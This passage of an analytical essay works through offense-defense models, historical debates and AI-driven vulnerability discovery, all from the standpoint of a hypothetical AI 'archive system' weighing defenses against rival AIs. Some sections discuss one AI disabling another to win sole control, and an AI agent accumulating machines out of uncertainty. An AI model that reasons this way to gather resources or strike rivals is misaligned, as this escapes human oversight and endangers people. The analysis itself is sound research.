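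The model has other limits, several of which Bressler and colleagues point out. It assumes that the two states have the same wealth and the same wants, that *k* never changes, and that no third party can help either one. In reality, two states might also unite voluntarily, which would end the arms spending without a war. Leaders also often think attack is easier than it is, as Germany's did when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, so a war they expect to be quick can last for years.

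If even the winner of a war loses more than it gains, neither state attacks, however low *k* is. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position. With the sample numbers above, the condition holds only if the costs of war exceed 60 percent of one state's income in every later period.

### Covering every weak point

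In all these models, a larger attack has at least a slightly better chance of success, but this isn't true of every kind of attack. For example, if only one person at a time can reach a door's lock, bringing more burglars won't get the door open faster.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show how this could work for software. A program contains *N* flaws that would let someone break in. The attacker and the defender both search for them, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. If both find the same flaw, the defender fixes it and the attacker gains nothing. If only the attacker finds it, the attacker has a zero-day, a flaw that it can use because the defender doesn't know about it. With attacking effort *A* and defending effort *D*, the expected number of zero-days is:

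E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't be more than *N*. The rest is the fraction the defender has missed. The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws, along with the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day. *k* is that effort divided by the defender's.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed for one zero-day | *k* |
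|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | Unlimited |

When both sides make little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains as both search harder. After the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker has trouble finding one the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because growing investment favors offense first and defense later. So *k* can change when both sides spend more, even without any new invention.

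The last row matters most for a small agent. A defender that has found all ten flaws is as safe from an attacker that puts in ten billion units of effort as from one that puts in ten, because there are no flaws left to find. In the row above, where the defender has missed one flaw, even an enormous attacker gets only that one. Once a defender has covered its own attack surface, the size of its rival no longer matters, even if the rival is willing to attack however many resources that takes.

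In the first model's notation, full coverage takes a fixed amount *C*, so the required share is *C*/*B*, whatever *E* is. If *C* is 1,000 machines, an archive with 5,000 uses a fifth of its resources on defense. An archive with 500 doesn't have enough machines for full coverage and would have to grow first. But it could stop growing once it had enough for both its documents and its defenses, whereas in the first model it could never stop.

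In their software model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each side keeps finding flaws at a steady rate until none are left. The model also depends on the defender fixing each flaw before anyone exploits it, and on the attacker having no other way in, such as bribing an engineer.

They relaxed some of these assumptions and found that the basic pattern still held. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, for example because they use similar tools, the defender does better. Diminishing returns make the last flaws much harder to find, but don't restore the advantage a larger attacker would have. Suppose each unit of effort turns up one of 1,000 flaws at random, including flaws the defender has already found. After 1,000 units, the defender would still have missed about 368. Bringing the expected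 number of missed flaws down to 0.01 would take about 11,500 units, and that amount doesn't depend on the attacker.

New flaws are a bigger problem, because the defender never reaches full coverage if programmers add flaws faster than the defender can find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools could eventually favor defense decisively if they find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. Until the tools reach that point, they might help attackers more than defenders.

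### Invasions, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker needs a local advantage to break through, so it masses its troops at a few points, but only so many fit at one point before they get in each other's way.

In their example, the border has ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. One unit is the largest force that fits at one point. If each side has one unit, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point, and 0.8 units of the attacker's force get through. That amount rises to 1.2 with two units each, is 0.8 again with four, and is zero with five.

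With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker needs more than one unit to break through at any point, but no more than one fits there. So an attacker with 500 units does no better than an attacker with five. The model leaves out reinforcements, treats every point on the border as equally easy to attack, and assumes that losses rise in proportion to the enemy's numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more realistic assumptions don't remove the basic effect.

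The Normandy landings of 1944 show both parts of the mechanism. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated on five beaches. One of these, Sword Beach, was already getting congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have guarded every plausible site, while the Allies would have had little room to land more men.

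A circular territory with a quarter of the area of another has half the border, so it has twice as much border to guard for each unit of land. Staying small therefore reduces the total defense an agent needs, but it may increase the share of its resources that goes to defense.

Missile defense seems to follow a different rule. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires its own missiles at incoming ones. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and every missile that gets past them hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. The ship is therefore worse off when both sides add missiles in the same proportion.

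To keep the expected number of hits to one, the ship needs 24 interceptors against eight missiles, or three for each. Against 64 missiles it needs 384, or six for each. The defender can't avoid this by launching huge numbers of interceptors at once, because they would start to interfere with one another. So if the archive depended on such a system, the size of its rival's arsenal would matter even more than in the first model, where doubling the attack only doubles the defense required.

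Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drone swarms. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements, and take on several attackers one after another, so enough of them might block every air route to a target. If so, swarms will favor defense once they are large enough. Otherwise, they will scale like missiles and favor whoever can build more.

The archive system can work out how much defense it needs by examining only its own weak points if three conditions hold: fully covering a weak point stops almost any attack there, the system can fully cover all its weak points at once, and an attack that fails at every weak point fails overall. Otherwise, it also has to keep track of its rivals.

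### Getting the defenses ready in time

Full coverage doesn't help if the archive system is attacked before finishing it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this race in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft about whether the future will belong to one superintelligence or several. In their model, two AI systems develop along the same path, with one behind the other. Either can prepare an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival, or a defense that stops all attacks from then on.

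The leader can win if preparing its attack takes less time than the laggard's delay plus the time the laggard needs for its defense. If an attack takes 30 days, and the laggard is 15 days behind and needs three days for its defense, the laggard is ready after 18 days and survives. If an attack takes six days and the laggard is 60 days behind, the leader can disable it before it starts its defense. The laggard can win only if its delay plus the time it needs for an attack is less than the time the leader needs for a defense.

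In this model, a small agent has a reason to be quick or early, but not necessarily large, because resources matter only because they shorten the time an agent needs. If the archive system finishes its defenses before any rival can attack, it doesn't need to keep up with its rivals afterward. But this assumes that a finished defense works forever. If rivals keep inventing new attacks, the archive system has to finish a new defense before each one is ready, and a rival that grows much faster may leave it less and less time.

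Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that the leader would usually want to attack unless failure brought a substantial penalty, because victory would remove a competitor for good. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the laggard alone at 50, and a failed attack at 40. It does better by attacking if its chance of success is greater than one in six. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to zero, that chance would have to be greater than one in two.

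An attack is less attractive when there are more agents. A leader that wants sole control has to defeat every rival, and while it is attacking one, another may attack it. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a rival it hasn't noticed may already be preparing to strike.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AI systems whose goals limit how much they can gain from total victory, which would make them satiable or close to it. If the leader in the example valued victory at 51 instead of 100, attacking would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were better than 91 percent. The archive system would then need far less protection, because even a modest chance of failure would deter the leader.

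## Can the balance be measured?

The archive system needs a figure for *k* to use the models above. Scholars have argued for decades about whether anyone can provide one, and they don't even agree on what it should cover.

### What belongs in the ratio

The narrowest definition of the balance includes only technology. Scholars who use it have mostly agreed that better mobility favors attackers, who have to travel, and that more firepower favors defenders, who only have to repel the attack. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) explains why they exclude other factors. Geography differs from one border to the next, so it can't support general predictions. And if the theory also includes politics and alliances, its supporters can explain any war afterward by picking whichever factor fits.

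But the narrow version is hard to apply to particular inventions. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber examined railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and challenged the usual view that some innovations favor attack and others defense. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists railroads among the main advantages defenders had in the First World War, even though helping armies move should favor attackers. Defenders tore up the tracks as they retreated, and countries used different gauges, so the invaders had to walk while the defenders brought up reinforcements by train.

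Van Evera's version of the balance therefore includes technology along with military doctrine, where armies are stationed, geography, alliances, and whether a government is popular enough to arm its citizens for guerrilla war. The defense analyst Stephen Biddle emphasizes how armies use their weapons. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, lists tactics, skill, experience, morale and leadership among the factors in this kind of assessment.

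Glaser and Kaufmann also include geography and several other factors. But they calculate the ratio as if both sides used their forces as well as they could, so a general's blunder can lose a war without changing the balance.

If skill counts, the archive system's *k* depends on how skilled its rival is, even among rivals with identical weapons. It might be 10 against a clumsy rival and 2 against a skilled one.

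### Germany in 1940

Germany's attack on France in May 1940 shows how much these choices matter. France fell in about six weeks, which suggests that attack was easy. France also had plenty of tanks, so technology alone doesn't explain the result. Van Evera credits blitzkrieg, a German doctrine of fast offensives combining tanks and infantry that few people outside Germany took seriously. The balance favored attack if doctrine counts, but it may not have under Glaser and Kaufmann's rule, because a French army that made the best use of its forces might have held.

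Alliances complicate the answer further. Van Evera points out that Britain sent only four divisions to the continent in 1939, when France had 84 and Germany 103, and that the United States had withdrawn into isolation. A large British army in France would have made Germany's attack harder, even with the same weapons.

The period and the opponent also matter. The German army that overran France couldn't cross the English Channel, and Germany lost the war it started against the Soviet Union in 1941. Measuring only the campaign in France would give a low *k*, while measuring Germany's whole attempt to dominate Europe would give a high one. The archive system needs a figure for a single campaign if losing its main site for six weeks would be fatal. A figure for the whole war is more relevant if the system can survive on hidden copies until its allies arrive.

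### Testing the theory against history

If the balance is real and measurable, it should help predict wars. Van Evera tested this by rating each period of European history since the late 18th century on whether conditions favored aggressors or defenders, which side leaders believed had the advantage, and how much the great powers fought.

| Period | Conditions favored | Leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
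|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–1945 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war followed the real balance loosely and the perceived balance very closely. The two columns differ only in the row for 1890–1918, so this conclusion depends on that one period. Van Evera calls the ratings "author's estimates", and he made them knowing when the wars had happened. For 1890–1918 he judged that weapons favored defenders and diplomacy favored aggressors, then decided that defenders had the advantage overall. Someone who gave diplomacy more weight could have filled in that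 row differently and removed the contrast.

The ratings also don't translate into values of *k*. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, and he calls a period offense-dominant if conquest was easier than usual. A period he calls offense-dominant could therefore have had a *k* of 2.

His second test, on ancient China, has a different weakness. Attack became stronger there after about 550 BC, as mass infantry replaced chariots and siege engines improved, and wars became more frequent and more savage. To measure the change, Van Evera cites the fall in the number of independent states from 200 in the eighth century BC to seven in the late fifth and one in the late third. But states disappear when others conquer them, so using this measure partly assumes the link between easy conquest and war that the test is supposed to establish.

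Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, criticized Van Evera's evidence in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, first presented in 1995. He objected that Van Evera called offensive advantages a common cause of European wars but cited only the First World War and ambiguous evidence from the Second. Fearon thinks changes in military technology and organization may even have had the opposite of the effect the theory predicts, because when conquest is easy, states risk total defeat and so have more reason to avoid war. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that hardly any leaders on record argued for caution on those grounds.

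Glaser and Kaufmann answer the broader objection that nobody can measure the balance. Military analysts already estimate how a campaign between two particular armies would go, and finding the ratio is much the same task. The estimate will be rough, but good enough to distinguish a border that is nearly impossible to cross from an easy one.

According to Blagden, critics including Biddle consider the ratio inherently unmeasurable and prefer more concrete quantities, such as the attacker's casualties per defender or per unit of territory taken. These are easier to count after a battle, but they don't directly measure how much money an attacker needs. For example, an attacker could lose few soldiers because it had spent heavily on armor.

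Blagden thinks participants in this dispute often expect the balance to explain too much. In his account, states compete for many political reasons, and the balance affects whether a state that already has a reason to attack thinks attacking is worthwhile. Easy conquest alone doesn't cause war, so a weak correlation between the balance and war doesn't prove that the balance is meaningless. He also warns that studying only wars gives a biased sample, because in every war at least one side thought fighting was worth the risk.

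This narrower role is enough for the archive system. It needs to know whether a particular rival with a reason to take its machines could do so without spending or losing more than that rival would accept, and it doesn't need a theory of when wars happen to judge that.

### Two estimates for one attack

Computer attacks might seem easier to measure, because they involve salaries and software instead of geography and morale. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Researchers discovered it in 2010.

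*Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimates that the defense spent seven dollars on Stuxnet for every dollar the attackers spent, which would make *k* about 0.14. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion. Slayton puts the attackers' costs at hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders' at tens of millions, as she explains in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, which suggests a *k* of about 10. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 70.

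Both figures compare what the two sides spent, so neither is strictly *k*, which depends on the least the attackers could have spent and still succeeded. It's also unclear how far the attackers succeeded, since Slayton estimates that Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

Malone's other results vary even more. He adds up the prices of firewalls, software, computers and wages, and finds that a typical defender spends $1.32 for each dollar a typical attacker spends. When he compares all defenders with all attackers, the defenders spend $131 for each dollar, about 100 times the figure for a single pair. For the 2007 attacks on Estonia's networks, the figure is $424.

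Slayton thinks the balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals. A complicated computer system contains many flaws, which helps attackers, but a well-run organization can check software before using it, install updates promptly and keep scanning for weaknesses. In her view, attackers' apparent advantage comes mostly from their simpler goals and defenders' poor management.

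Attacks with harder goals cost more. To damage Iran's centrifuges without being noticed, the attackers had to know how engineers controlled the pressure inside them. That knowledge usually isn't stored on a computer, so they needed spies and spent most of their money on them. A rival that wanted to sabotage the archive's cooling system might also have to learn how that particular building worked, while one that only wanted to read the documents might need just one stolen password.

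Even a *k* of 10 may not deter an attacker who wants the prize enough. Slayton estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on Stuxnet. She therefore includes benefits in the balance, comparing the attacker's gains minus its costs with the defender's. The models above use *k* for the cost of an attack and a separate *v* for the value of the prize, but both approaches require an estimate of how much the rival wants the prize.

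Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. He thinks researchers could estimate the odds of success from public records of break-ins and from war games. Slayton replies that victims conceal many break-ins and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, although those failures are part of the effort a success takes. She had also asked an organizer of a cyber defense exercise run by the US National Security Agency how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organizers didn't record this because logging every attempt would have distracted the participants, and they considered the exercise too artificial to provide good data.

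Slayton's own estimates cover a single, unusually well-documented attack. They took a lot of work and are still accurate only to within an order of magnitude. She considers that uncertainty one of her main findings.

### Does the balance ever change much?

If the balance rarely changed, the archive system could rely on history even without a precise figure. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that it rarely does. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate jumps up and down but shows almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Similarly, he notes that the price of computing power has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet.

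Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that war deaths don't measure the balance. Easy conquest may encourage more wars, but strong defenses can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. *k* could therefore change a lot while the death rate stays steady. O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1 percent. This might mean attack has often been strong enough for large powers to absorb small ones, though states also grow by purchase, voluntary union and settling empty land.

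The long-run average may not matter much to the losers anyway. A state destroyed during a brief period of offensive advantage gained nothing when defense recovered a century later. O'Keefe also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter on his essay suggested that this is instead because more of the world now fights at the same time. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population of the United Kingdom, by the commenter's figure, but hardly affected the global rate.

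Tabarrok also offers a reason to expect stability. He thinks defenders adapt the way oil users do. When the price of oil doubles, users switch to substitutes or find new supplies, so they suffer less than a simple projection would suggest. Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. It is also worth spending more to protect a more valuable target. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier.

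This argument concerns how much damage attackers do, and it doesn't show that *k* stays the same. In the rifle example, presidents stayed alive because the government spent more on protecting them. For a satiable agent, the extra protection is the problem, because it has to come out of a limited stock of machines. If every agent adapts as Tabarrok expects, the rate of successful attacks could stay flat for centuries while the archive system grew steadily larger to keep up.

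Adaptation can also fail. Suppose a rival invents a tool that can capture all 5,000 of the archive's machines, and the only protection takes 2,500 machines. By Tabarrok's rule the protection is worthwhile, because it takes fewer machines than the rival could capture. But the archive system needs 3,000 machines for its documents, so it can spare only 2,000. A larger agent with the same problem could spare the 2,500.

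Defenders also need time to learn from attacks. The Secret Service could learn from one shooting and protect the next president, but an archive that loses everything in the first attack has nothing left to protect. Tabarrok also thinks that a technology that makes attack easier may do little to shift power between rivals, because every attacker has to defend itself too. O'Keefe agrees that this gives states a reason to develop defenses against their own new weapons, but he doubts that a hostile AI would always need such defenses. An AI that didn't need to breathe could poison the atmosphere without endangering itself. The archive system doesn't breathe either, but an expansionist might find a weakness that only the archive has, such as its reliance on one kind of disk.

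### When leaders misjudge the balance

Rivals act on what they believe about *k*, so misjudging it can be as dangerous as a low *k*. Van Evera's main example is the period before 1914. Machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railroads had made defense extremely strong, but generals persuaded governments and the public that the next war would end quickly in a decisive offensive. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because he thought the fighting would be decided before reservists arrived, which would take three or four weeks.

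That belief had many of the effects that easy conquest would have had. France adopted an offensive war plan in 1913, and Russia did the same in 1914. Governments felt that an ally's defeat would endanger them, so they backed allies even when those allies acted aggressively. During the crisis of July 1914, Russia and France mobilized early because they feared being too late. Van Evera thinks these pressures helped cause the war, and the real strength of defense then made it last four years.

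In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union made the opposite error and overestimated defense. German expansion therefore alarmed them less, and they did less to unite against it, which helped Hitler. After nuclear weapons arrived, leaders overestimated offense again, as they had in 1914. In Van Evera's view, these weapons made the superpowers almost impossible to conquer, but leaders were slow to understand this and competed much harder than they needed to.

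Some scholars see the pattern of 1914 repeated in beliefs about cyberattacks. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* argues that American military leaders overrate attack because they equate spying and brief disruption with lasting damage to a system, which takes far more skill to cause. But the Cato Institute points out that there is so little evidence about cyber conflict that people can believe almost anything about which side has the advantage.

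A rival that underestimates *k* can hurt the archive system even if its attack fails. If the real *k* is 3 and the archive has 1,667 machines' worth of defenses, a rival needs to commit about 5,000 machines to win. A rival that thinks *k* is 0.5 will expect to win with fewer than 900. An attack that size will fail, but if each failed attack destroys 200 of the archive's machines, two attacks will leave too few for both the documents and the defenses.

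The archive system can correct this mistake by showing how strong its defenses are, but that may reveal how to beat them. If it makes the opposite mistake and overestimates how easy attack is, it will build forces it doesn't need and frighten its neighbors.

### Insuring against the worst plausible ratio

Van Evera also describes an effect that occurs even when no one is wrong. States that are unsure of one another's forces prepare for the strongest enemy they think they might face, because underspending could be disastrous, while overspending is only wasteful. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about *k*.

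The model of a rival that attacks only when it pays can show how large the effect is. When the attacker values each of the archive's machines as much as one of its own (*v* = 1), the archive system must devote a share 1/*k* of its resources to defense. The remaining share, 1 − 1/*k*, has to include the 3,000 machines that look after documents. So the smallest safe size for the archive is:

*B* = 3,000/(1 − 1/*k*)

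| *k* | Smallest safe size, in machines |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3,104 |
| 10 | 3,334 |
| 3 | 4,500 |
| 1.5 | 9,000 |
| 1.1 | 33,000 |
| 1 or less | No size is enough |

The archive system is safe with its 5,000 machines if *k* is at least 2.5. Suppose its best estimate is 3, but it can't rule out 1.1. To be safe even at 1.1, it needs 33,000 machines, more than six times what it has, though no rival has threatened it and its goals haven't changed. A second archive with the same doubts will see those machines and may raise its own estimate of what it needs.

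So uncertainty alone can push a satiable agent to accumulate machines, as long as the unfavorable values of *k* are close to one. If the agent is sure that *k* is between 10 and 100, the exact value hardly matters, because the required size only falls from 3,334 machines to 3,031 across that range. If it believes *k* might be 0.5, extra machines won't protect it in that case, so it would do better to look for allies or a different kind of defense.

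An agent that accepts some risk can ignore very unlikely values of *k*. If *k* never changed, an archive would take this risk only once, and if it guessed correctly, it would stay safe from this kind of rival for good. But any new weapon or defense could change *k*, so an archive meant to run forever has to take the risk repeatedly.

Better information can replace some of these machines. If the archive system could show that *k* is at least 2, it would need 6,000 machines instead of 33,000. It could use 10,000 machines for research for a while and still save machines overall, provided it could borrow or rent them.

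### What a usable measurement would need

The measurement can be rough, because the archive system mainly needs to know that *k* is comfortably above the level at which its defenses would take more resources than it has. An estimate of 100 that might be ten times too high is good enough, since a *k* of 10 is still safe, but an estimate of 3 with the same margin of error is nearly useless.

Knowing the direction of change isn't enough either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines whether AI will make computer attacks easier or harder relative to defense, and sets aside which side has the advantage today. The answer could help a government decide what research to fund. But if AI doubled *k* from 0.4 to 0.8, the archive still couldn't defend itself against a rival that valued the archive's machines as highly as its own.

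The figure also has to apply to a particular rival and a particular aim, such as capturing the machines in working order. It should include the attacker's failed attempts and its experts' wages, and it should not be derived from the outcomes it is meant to predict. Estimating Garfinkel and Dafoe's contest success function would also require results for many combinations of attacking and defending budgets, since one attack at one budget gives only a single point.

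The archive system could collect such data by hiring outsiders to attack an exact copy of itself, logging every attempt and raising their budget until they got in. This resembles the experiment that Lynn-Jones imagined at an army training center. Security companies already run controlled attacks on their clients' systems, though usually to find weaknesses rather than estimate a ratio. If 3,000 independent attacks at a given budget all failed, the system could be about 95 percent confident that such an attack succeeds less than once in a thousand tries.

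That result would apply only to attackers like the ones it hired. A rival might have better experts, a bribed employee or a weapon nobody has invented yet. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication about military affairs, warned that past attempts to predict changes in the balance had often failed. The archive system would have to keep repeating its tests and hold some machines in reserve for attacks it hadn't thought to try.

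## Software: finding flaws, fixing them and proving their absence

The archive system could run tests like these most easily on its own software, because it can copy a program exactly and attack the copy repeatedly. Software also gives a small agent its best chance of achieving the full coverage described in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where a defender that has found every flaw is as safe from a huge rival as from a small one. The obstacle used to be skilled labor, because security experts are scarce and don't have time to find every flaw in most programs.

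AI systems can now do much of this work, but attackers have them too. The archive system therefore benefits only if it can repair its flaws before a rival exploits them, using the machines it has to spare.

### What it costs to find a flaw

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs. For the final, which ended in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

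The search was cheap. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists spent a total of $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $152 per completed task, such as demonstrating or patching a flaw. The systems analyzed 54 million lines of code, at about two thirds of a cent per line. These figures exclude the labor of designing the systems, and the top three prizes alone came to $8.5 million. But the archive system wouldn't have to pay for that work again, because the teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

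The success rates are limited evidence of safety, because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. Finding 86 percent of the planted flaws doesn't mean finding 86 percent of them all. All seven systems also missed the same nine planted flaws, which a defender has to worry about. The systems found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams wrote 11 patches for these, all for Java programs. The finalists kept looking after the contest, for a bonus pool of $1.4 million, and had found 83 more flaws in real software by March 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

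A larger case followed in October 2026, involving PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70 percent of the world's websites. ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026) describes two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem since at least 2024. They had considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, but the work stalled because nobody could see a practical way to exploit the flaws.

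That judgment changed when researchers used AI to turn the old bug into working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two critical flaws, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

Two friendly teams found the same flaw at about the same time, which suggests that a hostile team could have found it too. Such overlap also helps defenders who search first, as Garfinkel and Dafoe found. So far this favors an agent like the archive system, which can afford a search at these prices, but a search only produces a list of flaws to fix.

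### Why installation is the slow step

Somebody has to write, test and publish a patch for each flaw, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install it. AI has sped up writing patches the most. Installing them still depends on thousands of owners, each with a different mix of programs that the patch might disrupt.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the new version with the old one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, cites a Google report that hackers now use AI to analyze patches this way. Once a patch is published, users have to install it before attackers who have studied it can exploit the flaw.

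Suppose the archive system takes ten days to test and install an update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites earlier research finding that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit. At that speed, the archive system would finish 11 days ahead of an attacker who started when the patch came out. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the archive is exposed for nine days. With 12 serious patches a year and no overlap between the exposed periods, it would be exposed for 108 days a year. Writing the patches faster wouldn't reduce this exposure, which starts only after a patch is public.

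Attackers sometimes start even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the two PHP flaws, nicknamed "PHP2Shell", came on October 17, four days before the patches. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Owners who couldn't update at once had to choose between running a vulnerable site and shutting it down. Some government services in Britain, Finland and Japan were disrupted, and some sites stayed offline because their owners were waiting for the right patch or still testing it.

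Many servers run old versions of PHP, which are harder to patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for four branches, 8.2 to 8.5, but branches 8.1 and older get no official fix. To get one, the owners of servers on those older branches have to move to a newer version, which may break programs written for the old one.

The attacks did less damage than the warnings suggested they might. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* shows that some attacks eventually succeeded. During two months of secret preparation, Cloudflare and others had built protections that could block attacks on unpatched sites. Without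 that head start, those sites might have had no protection except the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

### Patches that break things

A faulty patch can do the same harm as an attack, so installing every patch immediately is a risky remedy for slow installation. Large organizations had a string of outages in November 2026. On November 17, a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communication went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

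A bad repair can go unnoticed for a long time. Microsoft traced its November 11 outage in part to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. A week of testing would probably not have caught the defect. Apple's outage on November 17 also came from an internal update, and a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase. The Federal Aviation Administration's network failed for a separate reason, and the failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

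The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Only the NSA outage has a stated connection to flaws found by AI, so the month's outages are weak evidence about how often urgent patching causes failures. They do show that even organizations with far more staff than the archive system can't always predict what an update will do.

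How quickly to install a patch depends on whether an outage or a break-in would be worse. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of stopping the archive for a day, five days of testing would cut that to 0.5 percent, and each of those days carries a 0.1 percent chance of a successful attack. Testing then lowers the risk of an outage by 1.5 percentage points but adds a 0.5 percent risk of a break-in. An air traffic network might well accept that trade. The archive system can tolerate a day offline but perhaps not an intruder who deletes its documents, so it should install the patch at once. This is one of the few cases where the system's modest purpose makes its defense simpler.

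### Who gains more from the same tools

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has studied whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. His longer paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and lists 44 effects he expects AI to have. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) draws the policy lessons. He concludes that there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. But he thinks AI is likely to make systems harder to attack as long as it doesn't discover flaws faster than defenders can deal with them.

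Part of his case for the defense is that defenders design the systems under attack. They can slow down suspicious connections and require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. They can also run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder may have to limit its computing power to avoid notice. If the archive system required confirmation before any program deleted more than 100 documents an hour, an intruder that worked a thousand times faster than a human hacker would gain very little from its speed.

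In *Tipping the Scales*, Caleb Withers (2025) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but he is less confident that such advantages will last. He points out that today's intruders usually have to exchange messages with their human controllers, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. An AI system that could adapt by itself inside a network might need few such messages or none. Lohn's point about computing power would still apply, though less so in an archive with thousands of machines the intruder might be able to use.

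For a small agent, Withers's most important argument is that a thorough AI search for flaws costs more as the amount of code grows, because the most capable models find more the longer they run. Ordinary security software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run on one more machine. A defender has to pay to search all the code, while an attacker can choose one part.

Suppose the archive's software has 100 parts, and whoever searches a part more thoroughly finds flaws the other side missed. If the defender spends $10,000 on each part, or $1 million in total, an attacker can win by spending slightly more than $10,000 on one part, so *k* is about 0.01. If the archive system could manage with five parts, *k* would rise to 0.2. Deleting software would therefore improve *k* twentyfold, though attack would still be much cheaper than defense.

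Sharing the bill has limited benefits. If 1,000 agents use the same 100 parts and split the $1 million, each pays only $1,000, a tenth of what the attacker spends. But the attacker can use what it finds against all of them, so *k* for the group is still 0.01.

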